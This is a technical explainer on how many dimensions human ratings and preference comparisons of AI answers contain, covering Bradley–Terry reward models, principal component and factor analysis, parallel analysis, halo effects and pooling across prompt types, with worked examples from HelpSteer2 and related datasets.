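# How many dimensions human feedback on AI outputs contains, and how to test them

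## What is counted when preferences are said to have dimensions

Companies train AI language models partly on human judgements. People rate a model's answers or choose between them, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what people favoured. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The judgements depend on many things at once, such as an answer's correctness, length and tone, and whether it refuses the request, so analysts ask how many independent dimensions the judgements contain. A dimension here is an independent direction of variation in a table of data. The same people judging the same four answers can yield counts of one, two or four, depending on how an analyst arranges the judgements in the table.

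### From judgements to a single score

A rating is a score for one answer on its own, say from 1 to 5. A pairwise comparison records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater preferred. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes interfaces that also record how strongly the rater prefers the chosen answer, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale without one. Developers commonly discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only which answer was preferred.

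They use the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores new answers and so stands in for the human raters while the AI system learns. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each answer to a prompt one score, r, and sets the chance that answer X beats answer Y at

P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_X − r_Y))).

A gap of 1 between the scores means X wins 73% of the time, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. The gap equals the log-odds of winning (the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing). The predictions depend only on these gaps. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2*, which presents a dataset of human ratings from Nvidia, that adding the same amount to every score on one prompt therefore changes no prediction, so an answer that scores 4 on one prompt need not be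 better than an answer that scores 2 on another.

A single score has one dimension by construction. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, lists what that score has to reflect, including helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format and length, as well as the rater's culture and the interface the rater used. Giving each answer several sub-scores and adding them up with fixed weights does not add a dimension. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, a study of ratings for game-playing programs, that the weighted sum is again one number per player, so the model is equivalent to the ordinary single-score one. Whoever chooses such a reward model fixes the number of dimensions at one before seeing any data, so a good fit is no evidence that people care about only one thing.

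The data can still show that one score per answer fits badly. If X beats Y and Y beats Z, each with log-odds 1, the formula implies that X beats Z with log-odds 2. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that one score per answer suffices if and only if the log-odds around every loop of three answers (X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X) sum to zero. A rock-paper-scissors cycle breaks this condition badly, since all three scores come out equal and the model predicts 50% for every match. Judgements can also break it without a cycle. If X beats Z with log-odds 1 instead of 2 in the first example, the ranking X, Y, Z is consistent, but the loop sums to 1. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022), about the chess rating system that uses the same formula, claims in its subtitle that real-world games are like this second example, transitive but not additive.

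Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, tested the cyclic case on language-model answers. They built four sets of looping preferences where, for example, honesty beats truthfulness, truthfulness beats helpfulness and helpfulness beats honesty. A Bradley–Terry reward model predicted between 50% and 63% of the comparisons, while a model with several numbers per answer predicted all of them. If the three comparisons in such a loop are equally common, a strict ranking can get at most two-thirds of them right. The loops were constructed from UltraFeedback, a dataset of ratings by AI systems, so the result concerns what a single score can represent and doesn't measure how often people's judgements loop.

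### Four tables, four counts

Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest. Answer A gives concrete steps as a list, B gives concrete steps in prose, C is a vague list, and D is vague prose. All raters prefer concrete steps. Half of them also like lists, and the other half like prose.

| Answer | Concrete steps | Layout | Helpfulness, list-likers | Helpfulness, prose-likers | Mean helpfulness | Mean correctness |
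|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | list | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
| B | yes | prose | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| C | no | list | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| D | no | prose | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |

One possible table has answers in its rows and rating scales in its columns, with each cell averaged over the raters. In the example, these are the last two columns. After subtracting each column's average, the helpfulness scores are +1, +1, −1, −1 and the correctness scores are half that. Each column is a multiple of the other, so the table has rank one, where rank is the smallest number of dimensions that reproduces a table exactly. Taste in layout disappears because the two halves of the raters cancel out. HelpSteer2 is a table of this type, with 21,362 answers rated on five scales (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity). Wang and colleagues had at least three people rate each answer, kept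 the three ratings in closest agreement, and then dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. They acknowledge that such gaps can come from personal preference as well as from error. Counting dimensions on this table therefore excludes much of the disagreement between raters by design.

An analyst can also make a table with a row for each pair of answers and a column for each feature of the text, where each cell gives the difference between the two answers on that feature. For A against B, the row is 0 for concreteness and +1 for list layout; for A against D, it is +1 and +1. The rows for all six pairs are combinations of these two, so the table's rank is two. The raters' choices are not in the table, so they cannot affect this count. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) build such tables for seven datasets in *What's in My Human Feedback?*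 They subtract one answer's embedding (the list of numbers by which a language model represents a text) from the other's, then train a small network to represent the difference using a fixed set of 32 features, about four of which are active for any one pair. They chose the number 32 themselves; larger sets gave them redundant features and predicted raters' choices hardly any better. They check which features predict those choices only in a later step.

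The contents of such a table also depend on where the answers came from, because raters can only express preferences about ways in which the two answers differ. Movva and colleagues compare two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose raters had the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its answers from 21 different models, and its features concern style, tone and refusal. Community Alignment used one model, which was told to write four answers with diverse values to each prompt, and its features concern topics and values.

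If the rows are raters and the columns are answers, the table shows the disagreement again. List-likers rate the four answers 4, 3, 2, 1, and prose-likers rate them 3, 4, 1, 2. Subtracting the overall average, 2.5, from every cell leaves two rows that are not multiples of each other, so the rank is two. Many analysts would first subtract each answer's mean rating, which leaves +½, −½, +½, −½ for one group and the reverse for the other, a table of rank one. Both counts are correct, because raters respond to two things but disagree about only one. Similarly, raters in Community Alignment strongly favour lists overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them prefer paragraphs.

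The remaining table has answers in both the rows and the columns, and each cell holds the log-odds that the row answer beats the column answer. The values assume that every rater chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, with their own ratings as scores. Every rater puts A two points above C, so the log-odds are 2. The list-likers put A three points above D and the prose-likers put it one point above, so A wins 95% of the time in the first group and 73% in the second. Overall, A wins 84% of the time, which gives log-odds of 1.67.

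| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.67 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1.67 | 2 |
| C | −2 | −1.67 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −1.67 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

This table has rank four, the highest possible, even though one score per answer would predict it almost perfectly. Those scores would give 86% for every match between a concrete and a vague answer, where the true figures are 88% and 84%. The extra rank comes from averaging over raters who disagree. Each cell is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal, and Balduzzi and colleagues note that such a table always has even rank. A table that obeys Bradley–Terry exactly therefore has rank two, unless every answer ties. A pure rock-paper-scissors cycle among three answers also has rank two, so rank can't distinguish it from a Bradley–Terry table.

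*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) sets out a more useful split, in which any who-beats-whom table divides in exactly one way into a part that one score per answer can reproduce and a cyclic part. For m answers, the cyclic part can have up to (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 dimensions, which is 1 for three answers and 36 for ten. In practice, nobody fits all 36. Zhang and colleagues instead gave each answer an embedding of a chosen length and trained on about 80,000 comparisons. On a benchmark of preference judgements, length 6 did best when they started from a language model with 2 billion parameters, and length 8 did best with one of 8 billion. With the larger model, lengths 2 to 8 all scored within about half a percentage point of each other. The best length changed with the model even though the table and the comparisons were held fixed, so neither number is strong evidence about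 the raters.

### Components, factors and noise

Exact rank is of little use on real ratings, because a little noise in each column is enough to make all the columns linearly independent, and the rank then equals the number of scales. Analysts instead measure how much of the variation a few dimensions account for, most commonly with principal component analysis. Each principal component is a weighted sum of the measured variables that captures as much of the remaining variance as possible.

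The simplest case has two scales, each standardised to variance 1, with correlation r between them. The sum of the two scores divided by √2 has variance 1 + r, and their difference divided by √2 has variance 1 − r. When r is positive, these are the first and second principal components, and the variance each accounts for is called its eigenvalue. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.943, so the eigenvalues are 1.943 and 0.057, and the first component accounts for 97% of the total variance of 2. Helpfulness and verbosity correlate at 0.06, so the eigenvalues are 1.06 and 0.94, and the variance is split almost evenly. The smaller eigenvalue is zero only if the scales correlate perfectly, so anyone counting dimensions has to decide how small an eigenvalue must be before they ignore it.

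Factor analysis assumes that an unobserved variable, called a factor, produces the correlations among the measured scales. Each scale equals the factor times a weight, plus a remainder that belongs to that scale alone. If two scales correlate at r = 0.5 and have equal weights, the factor explains half the variance of each, the remainder accounts for the other half, and no second factor is needed. Principal component analysis of the same two scales gives eigenvalues of 1.5 and 0.5, so the first component has 75% of the variance. The factor contributes 1.0 of that 1.5, and the remainders contribute 0.5. Factor analysis puts measurement noise in the remainders before counting dimensions, while principal component analysis spreads it over all the components.

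This advantage of factor analysis has a drawback, because the remainder also includes real content that only one scale measures. If verbosity correlates with nothing else in the table, factor analysis leaves it in the remainder with the noise, whereas principal component analysis gives it its own component with an eigenvalue near 1. Neither method removes an error that affects all the scales. If a rater in a generous mood raises every score, the scales become correlated, and both methods count that correlation.

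Noise also differs considerably between scales. On a measure of agreement between raters where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Wang and colleagues report 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness after all their filtering, but only 0.43 for both coherence and complexity. Independent errors of that size pull correlations towards 0 and eigenvalues towards 1, so the ratings appear to have more dimensions than the raters had in mind.

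### Judgements that depend on the prompt

How a property of an answer counts for or against it often varies across the table, although everything so far assumes that it doesn't. For example, raters like an answer that complies with a harmless request and dislike one that complies with a request for help with a crime. The type of prompt is then a conditioning variable, meaning something that changes how raters judge an answer. The instructions given to raters and the group they belong to can also be conditioning variables.

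In HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant, Movva and colleagues find that an answer that expresses uncertainty or deflects wins 14 percentage points less often, and so does an answer that engages with a violent or illegal request. These results can be described as one preference for compliance, positive for some prompts and negative for others, or as two preferences, one for help and one for safety. Whether an analyst counts one or two depends partly on whether they pooled the two types of prompt. Zhang and colleagues include this dependence on the prompt in their model, which computes the weight of each pair of embedding dimensions from the prompt alone.

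### What depends on the count

Developers have to decide whether to train on one reward score or several. The reward model of Wang and colleagues outputs five, one per rating scale. For two of their training methods, they combine three of the five into a "goodness" score, 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, and drop the other two. Because helpfulness and correctness are correlated at 0.94, the balance between their weights makes little difference for answers like those in the dataset. When scales vary independently, the weights determine which qualities the trained system gives up to gain others.

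More dimensions also need more data. For ten answers to one prompt, giving each answer a single score takes nine free numbers, because only the differences between scores matter, while a full table of pairwise preferences takes 45. Dimensions on which raters differ require data from every rater. Movva and colleagues fitted a personal weight for one feature, whether an answer used paragraphs or lists. After 16 conversations per person, the weight improved predictions of that person's other choices by about 1%.

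Many developers mix datasets, but raters in different datasets can reward opposite behaviour. On LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, refusing lowers an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest penalty for any feature that Movva and colleagues identified there. Many of those refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, which HH-RLHF raters reward. A reward model trained on both datasets without source labels therefore gets contradictory training signals about the same kind of answer. If the two groups of raters differ only in how much they weigh safety, adding a variable for the source could account for the disagreement, but the developer would still have to choose which group's weight to use. Movva and colleagues instead reversed the votes on up to 1,000 LMArena comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest. The model's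 accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%), and its other scores stayed within the margin of error.

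## Counting the dimensions in ratings on several scales

The usual way to count the dimensions in ratings of answers on several scales comes from psychology, where researchers developed it for tests and questionnaires. The analyst computes the correlation between each pair of scales and extracts the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix, then decides how many eigenvalues to keep, rotates the corresponding components until they line up with groups of scales, and names them. The data determine the correlations and eigenvalues, but the other steps involve choices, so two competent analysts can arrive at different numbers of dimensions.

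### A five-scale example

Suppose raters score answers on three content scales (correctness, completeness and relevance) and two manner scales (friendliness and politeness). Any two scales in the same group correlate at 0.7, and any two from different groups at 0.3.

| | Correct | Complete | Relevant | Friendly | Polite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Complete | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
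| Relevant | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Friendly | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Polite | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |

A difference between two scales in the same group, such as correctness minus completeness, has an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.7 = 0.30. The content scales have two independent differences and the manner scales have one, so three of the five eigenvalues are 0.30. The other two come from the group totals. When each total is divided by the square root of its number of scales, the variances are 1 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.4 for content and 1 + 0.7 = 1.7 for manner, and the covariance is 0.3 × √6 = 0.735. Half the sum of the variances is 2.05 and half their difference is 0.35, so the eigenvalues are 2.05 ± √(0.35² + 0.735²), or 2.86 and 1.24. The five eigenvalues add up to 5, the number of scales.

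The first component accounts for 57% of the variance. Its loadings (correlations with the scales) are 0.83 for content and 0.64 for manner, so it looks like general approval. The second component accounts for another 25%, with loadings of −0.34 for content and 0.67 for manner, and separates friendly but poor answers from accurate but cold ones. Both components combine the content and manner scales, so neither corresponds to just one of those groups.

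Rotation fixes this by turning the axes within the plane that the two components span. The varimax method keeps the axes at right angles. Here it gives one axis with loadings of 0.88 for content and 0.17 for manner, and another with 0.17 and 0.91. The axes now account for 2.38 and 1.72 instead of 2.86 and 1.24, but the total is still 4.10. An eigenvalue of 1.24 therefore doesn't measure how important manner is. Methods such as promax and oblimin let the axes correlate. Factor analysis with correlated factors reproduces this matrix exactly, using a content factor and a manner factor that correlate at 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. The analyst chooses the number of dimensions before rotating, so rotation cannot change it.

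Analysts name the factors last, and the names depend heavily on which scales remain. *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (2026) describes crowd ratings of machine translations and automatic summaries on pairs of opposite adjectives. The analysts removed pairs until eight were left for each type of text, grouped into four factors. They named the accuracy factor differently for translations and summaries because accuracy meant something different in each task. With an average of two pairs per factor, removing one more pair could easily have removed a dimension.

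### Deciding how many eigenvalues to keep

The eigenvalue-above-one rule keeps a component if it accounts for more variance than a single standardised scale. A scree plot shows the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, and the analyst keeps the components that come before the curve flattens. Both methods give two dimensions in the example. Scree plots of real data often slope down gradually, and analysts then disagree about where the curve flattens.

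The rule can count noise as dimensions. The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix always average 1, and chance correlations spread them out, so about half exceed 1 even if the scales are unrelated. With ten unrelated scales, the rule typically reports four or five dimensions. More data does not solve this, because the eigenvalues move closer to 1 but about half stay above it. A standard approximation for the largest eigenvalue of pure noise is (1 + √(scales/rows))². For ten scales, this gives about 1.50 with 200 rows and 1.15 with 2,000, though it runs slightly high for so few scales. An eigenvalue of 1.3 is therefore weak evidence of real correlation with 200 rows but good evidence with 2,000.

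Horn's parallel analysis, published in 1965, replaces the fixed cut-off with a simulated one. The analyst generates many random tables with as many rows and columns as the real one, computes their eigenvalues, and records the average or 95th percentile of the largest eigenvalue, the second largest and so on. The analyst then keeps real eigenvalues, starting with the largest, until one fails to exceed its random counterpart. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) follows the common practice of combining parallel analysis with a scree plot, a measure of model fit and a judgement about whether the factors make sense. Instead of generating random numbers, the analyst can shuffle each column of the real table, which preserves features such as ratings that bunch at the top of the scale.

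Parallel analysis can suggest how many factors a set of ratings contains, but not whether they are the ones a theory predicts. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) applied it to 90 questionnaire items about conversational agents, using 1,000 random tables and the 95th percentile as the cut-off. The analysis indicated seven factors, the number the theory predicted. However, two of the theory's dimensions, extraversion and honesty, did not appear among them, and one factor mixed helpfulness with social sensitivity, flexibility and the quality of the interaction.

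Parallel analysis can also report too few dimensions. If the correlations between content and manner in the example rise from 0.3 to 0.5, the eigenvalues become 3.32, 0.78 and three of 0.30. The two groups are still there, but both methods now report one dimension, because the second eigenvalue is below 1 and the second-largest random eigenvalue is above 1 at any sample size. The first component takes up most of the variance and leaves less for the second, which is still compared with eigenvalues from random tables that have no such first component. In this example, both methods miss the second group once the correlation across groups exceeds about 0.40.

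Parallel analysis can detect the second dimension if it is run on factors instead of components. This version first removes the variance that each scale shares with no other scale, which is 0.3 here. The second eigenvalue drops to 0.48, but random eigenvalues now centre on 0 instead of 1, so the analysis keeps the second dimension if there are enough rows. A newer rule, the empirical Kaiser criterion, lowers the benchmark for each eigenvalue according to how much variance the earlier ones explain. *Human- vs. AI-generated tests* (2025) says the criterion generally performs as well as parallel analysis or better. However, its benchmark never falls below 1, so it would also miss the second component eigenvalue of 0.78.

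Another approach is to keep enough components to reach a fixed share of the variance. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses 95% when comparing score tables from AI judges. In the original example, four components reach only 94%, so a 95% rule keeps all five. The number of components kept this way measures how compactly the table can be stored, which has little to do with how many things raters respond to.

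### Correlations in published ratings

Human ratings from two Nvidia datasets show how much the correlations between scales depend on the answers and on the raters. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) contains about 37,000 answers, each rated on five scales by one person. HelpSteer2 uses the same scales, but its answers come from stronger models and it averages three ratings per answer. *Poolwise* (2026) measures how reliable a single HelpSteer2 rating is, by comparing one rater with the others, and what share of each scale's variation lies between prompts.

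| Scale | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Reliability of one rating, HelpSteer2 | Share of variation between prompts, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.00 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker correlation for coherence to better models, which nearly always write coherently. The average coherence score in HelpSteer2 is 3.64 out of 4, and a scale that hardly varies tends to correlate weakly with other scales. Coherence would therefore look more like a separate dimension in the newer data even if people cared about it as much as before.

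Complexity is different because almost two-thirds of its variation is between prompts. A complexity component in the pooled table would mostly describe which questions users asked, and to a lesser extent how answers to the same question differ. Pooled correlations can differ from those within one type of prompt, so an analyst should repeat the count for each type.

The HelpSteer2 table gives each scale's correlation with helpfulness but not the six correlations among the other four scales, which also affect the eigenvalues. The most important missing correlation is between complexity and verbosity. If the other pairs are related only through helpfulness, the eigenvalues are about 2.36, 1.00, 0.95, 0.64 and 0.06 when complexity and verbosity are unrelated, and about 2.38, 1.43, 0.65, 0.48 and 0.06 when they correlate at 0.5. The eigenvalue rule clearly keeps two dimensions in the second case,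 but in the first it could keep one or two, because the second eigenvalue is so close to 1. Yet the first case has more distinct content, because complexity and verbosity vary separately. Rules with a cut-off at 1 are therefore poor at detecting a property that only one scale measures. The ratings are public, so anyone can compute the full correlation matrix.

With five scales and 21,362 rows, parallel analysis adds little to the eigenvalue rule, because random data of that size has a largest eigenvalue of only about 1.03, close to the rule's cutoff of 1. The random tables it uses also have independent rows, but *Poolwise* reports that the complexity ratings of two answers to the same prompt correlate at 0.65.

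Other human ratings also overlap heavily. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), 874 ratings of overall quality correlated at 0.66 with how interesting the response was, 0.57 with how well it kept to the context, and 0.50 with how natural it sounded. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 30 measures from a large evaluation called HUMAINE. Four eigenvalues exceeded 1. The three-factor and five-factor versions both produced impossible estimates, in which the factors explained more than 100% of a measure's variance. When the researchers fitted the five-dimension theory they had started from, the estimated correlation between task effectiveness and reasoning was 1.006. A correlation can't exceed 1, so raters evidently did not separate the two. This is good evidence against the five proposed dimensions. The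 evidence for exactly four is weaker, because it rests on the rule of counting eigenvalues above 1 and on four factors being more stable than three or five.

A published analysis can also use too few scales to test the number of factors it reports. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) fits four factors to eight scales for judging AI-written clinical summaries, using 118 rows of data. Eight scales have 28 correlations, and the four-factor model leaves only two degrees of freedom, so it was almost certain to fit. The factors account for 58% of the variance. Two sets of scores for the fourth factor could fit the data equally well and have a correlation as low as 0.16, so the analysis barely determines which summaries score high on that factor.

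Ratings written by AI models need a separate count because they describe how a model fills in a form. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 score about 256,000 answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They chose these four aspects and wrote separate scoring guidelines for each, so the number four comes from their design. One experiment gives indirect evidence that the scores overlap. They trained one reward model on the average of the four scores and another on a single overall score from GPT-4, adding the same human datasets to both. The two models' accuracies were within one percentage point of each other on three sets of human choices. On the fourth, the model trained on averaged scores reached 65.2%, against 62.0% for the other. Using one overall score lost little accuracy, but the average is also a single number, so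 the comparison can't show whether the four scores contain further dimensions.

Some scales in newer model-written ratings are close to duplicates. *XAI-Arena* (2026) had a language model rate explanations of AI decisions on eight scales and found strong correlations among clarity, simplicity and interpretability. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) compared 200 human evaluations of AI-written feedback for students with 2,000 by a language model, and found that the scales correlate differently in the two sets. The researchers still used five factors for both sets to keep them comparable, so the matching number doesn't show whether people and models use the same dimensions.

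### Why scales correlate

A correlation between two scales does not explain itself. Leising, Borgstede and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?*, distinguish five mechanisms. They write about judgements of people, but argue that the same mechanisms apply wherever people judge things in ordinary language. All five have plausible equivalents for AI answers:

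- A common cause can affect two properties. A stronger model writes answers that are both more accurate and better organised.
- One property can cause another. A longer answer makes more claims and so has more chances to be wrong.
- The words can overlap in meaning. A false statement lowers correctness by definition, and most people would also call the answer less helpful.
- The rater's overall attitude can colour every scale. Psychologists call this a halo effect, a term that goes back to Thorndike in 1920.
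- Raters can have habits that are independent of content, such as preferring high numbers or tending to agree with any statement.

Factor analysis cannot show whether a common dimension belongs to the answers or to the raters' impressions of them. Suppose five scales measure unrelated properties, but each also reflects the rater's overall impression with a weight of 0.6. Each pair of scales then correlates at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the correlation matrix has one eigenvalue of 1 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.44 and four of 0.64. A property of the answers that influenced all five scales with the same weights would produce the same matrix. All the methods above would correctly find one common dimension in either case.

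HelpSteer2 contains evidence that some of the overlap comes from individual raters. If a single rating has reliability r, the average of three has reliability 3r/(1 + 2r). The *Poolwise* figures give averages with a reliability of 0.83 for helpfulness and 0.84 for correctness. If a rater's deviations from the others were independent across the two scales, the averages could not correlate above √(0.83 × 0.84) = 0.83, but they correlate at 0.94. Using the higher agreement of 0.79 that Wang and colleagues measured after filtering raises the limit only to 0.92. So raters who are unusually harsh about an answer's helpfulness tend to be harsh about its correctness too. This could be a halo effect, or a rater who mistakenly thinks a claim is false may reasonably lower both scores.

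Experiments can separate these explanations better than correlations. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, paired normal answers with answers the same model wrote for a different prompt. Swapping makes an answer irrelevant to the prompt but doesn't change the accuracy of its facts, and raters had instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. They still rated swapped answers as less factual and more self-contradictory. They did not mark them down for repetition or formatting, so the bad impression affected only some of the scales.

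In their main experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave five models hidden instructions to write cautiously, assertively, simply or in complex language, or no instruction about style. They collected 1,500 answers. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated overall quality, marked errors, and rated assertiveness and complexity. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, the shares of answers with factual errors were:

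| Instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per instruction, so their figures of 12.5% and 24.6% represent around half a dozen and 14 answers, and the difference could be chance. The crowdworkers' failure to spot errors in assertive answers is far too large to be chance. The researchers acknowledge that they were not independent judges of their own hypothesis. Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with overall quality, although this doesn't show which influenced the other.

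The order of questions also affects how strongly scales correlate. In an earlier round with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores from people who had just checked for errors and from people who had not. Almost every type of error correlated more strongly with the first group's scores. When one person fills in all the scales in one sitting, as in many feedback datasets, some of the correlation between scales comes from the design of the form.

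These experiments used models from 2023. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) provides later but weak evidence against a halo effect. It analyses the reasons that HelpSteer2 raters wrote for their choices. Only 5.9% mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned agreement with the user's views or similar factors, which the paper takes as a sign that the instructions to focus on substance worked. The instructions may have worked, but raters who mistake confidence for accuracy would also write that the answer was accurate.

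*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured halo effects in 12 AI judges that scored essays on several traits. It defined halo as the correlation among trait scores that remains after a statistical model accounts for the essays' quality. The raw correlations were between 0.48 and 0.79, but the study does not treat them as evidence of halo, because good writers tend to do well on all traits. The halo estimates depended on whose ratings the model was fitted to. For the same human raters, they were between 0.00 and 0.26 when the researchers used human ratings alone, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when they added the AI judges' ratings. In the combined fit, no AI judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters on either set of essays. The study concludes that halo figures from different set-ups can't be compared.

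Some developers try to prevent halo effects when they collect the ratings. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its AI judges consider one criterion at a time for this reason. Hosking and colleagues went further and had different people rate errors, quality and assertiveness, so one person's overall impression could not influence all three.

### Inconsistent raters and shared habits

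Noise in ratings normally weakens correlations, but some inconsistency is systematic. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied PluriHarms, a dataset where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They found seven pairs of similar prompts that the same people had rated, three of which had the same meaning in different words. In those three pairs, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help with sabotaging a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

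The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority label, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more lenient, so adding more raters won't average out the bias.

At least part of this has a simpler explanation. A person who rates nearly everything above 90 can't give two similar prompts scores that differ by 15 points, the threshold for inconsistency. Harsh raters therefore almost always count as consistent, so filtering for consistency partly selects for harshness. The 18.6% measures how much the labels depend on who remains in the pool, not whether the filtered labels are more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

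A rater's general tendency to score high or low shifts every scale in the same direction, so it raises correlations, whereas random noise lowers them. It can produce a factor even when the scales are unrelated. Suppose five unrelated scales each have variance 1, but every rater adds a personal constant to all their scores, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across raters. The constant adds 0.25 to each variance and covariance, so every pair of scales correlates at 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. The largest eigenvalue is then 1.8 and the other four are 0.8, so both the eigenvalue rule and parallel analysis give one factor. Parallel analysis doesn't prevent this because it only rules out factors that arise by chance. If each row averages three different raters, the largest eigenvalue falls to 1.31, which is still far above the noise level in a dataset as large as HelpSteer2.

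The problem is worse when each row of the table is a person. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) averages each participant's ratings over their conversations and correlates the averages. Fluency, factuality and helpfulness form a cluster. Averaging removes differences between answers and keeps each person's rating habits, so the same cluster would appear if some participants gave higher scores than others on every scale, although models that are good at one may well be good at the others too. Participants' ratings had little correlation with what they had said beforehand that they valued, which suggests that the cluster does not mainly reflect their stated values.

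If each person rates many answers, an analyst can subtract that person's average from each scale, which removes any constant tendency to rate high or low. Including a scale where high numbers are bad, such as rudeness, helps distinguish a habit of picking high numbers from a halo effect. Someone with the habit will rate an answer high on both helpfulness and rudeness, while someone who likes the answer will rate it high on helpfulness and low on rudeness. Neither step removes a halo effect specific to one person and one answer, so an analyst who suspects one needs different people to rate different qualities of the same answer.

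## How a conditioning variable creates or hides dimensions

Most tables of ratings pool answers that people judged under different conditions. Pooling changes the correlations between scales, and therefore the eigenvalues and the number of dimensions found. It can make one dimension look like two, or make unrelated scales seem to measure the same thing. In an earlier example, five unrelated scales acquired a common factor because the table pooled raters who scored everything higher with raters who didn't.

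### What pooling does to a covariance

The covariance of two scales is the average product of their deviations from their means. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation. Suppose the rows of a table come from several contexts, such as harmless and dangerous prompts. An answer's deviation from the pooled mean has two parts: the answer's distance from the mean of its own context, and that context mean's distance from the pooled mean. Multiplying the deviations on two scales therefore gives four products. Two of them multiply an answer's deviation on one scale by its context's deviation on the other. These average zero within every context, because deviations from a mean always do. The other two products remain:

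pooled covariance = average covariance within contexts + covariance of the context means

The identity weights each context by its share of the rows. For two contexts with shares p and 1 − p, the last term is the product of p(1 − p), the gap between the context means on one scale, and the gap on the other. The identity is exact, and it also holds for a single scale if variances replace covariances.

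Principal component analysis and factor analysis start from the pooled matrix, which sums the covariance within contexts and the covariance due to differences between their means, so neither method can separate the two. Pooling two contexts adds at most one dimension through their means, however many scales the table has, because two points lie on a line. For k contexts, the limit is k − 1 dimensions.

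The identity applies to covariances, not correlations. Suppose two scales correlate at +0.8 in one context and −0.8 in another, and both scales have a standard deviation of 1 in the first context and 0.5 in the second. The covariances are 0.8 and −0.2, which average 0.3 if the contexts are mixed equally. The average variance is 0.625, so the pooled correlation is 0.48, even though the two correlations average zero. A context where raters use more of the scale has more influence on the pooled result.

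### Sign reversal

Suppose raters score answers for compliance (how fully the answer does what the user asked) and for overall quality. The two scales correlate at +0.8 on harmless prompts and at −0.8 on dangerous ones. Within either type of prompt, the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2, so one component accounts for 90% of the variance. Because both scales have mean 0 and variance 1 within each type, the pooled correlation is the weighted average of +0.8 and −0.8.

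| Share of harmless prompts | Pooled correlation | Eigenvalues | Share of variance, first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.8 | 1.8 and 0.2 | 90% |
| 75% | 0.4 | 1.4 and 0.6 | 70% |
| 50% | 0 | 1 and 1 | 50% |
| 25% | −0.4 | 1.4 and 0.6 | 70% |
| 0% | −0.8 | 1.8 and 0.2 | 90% |

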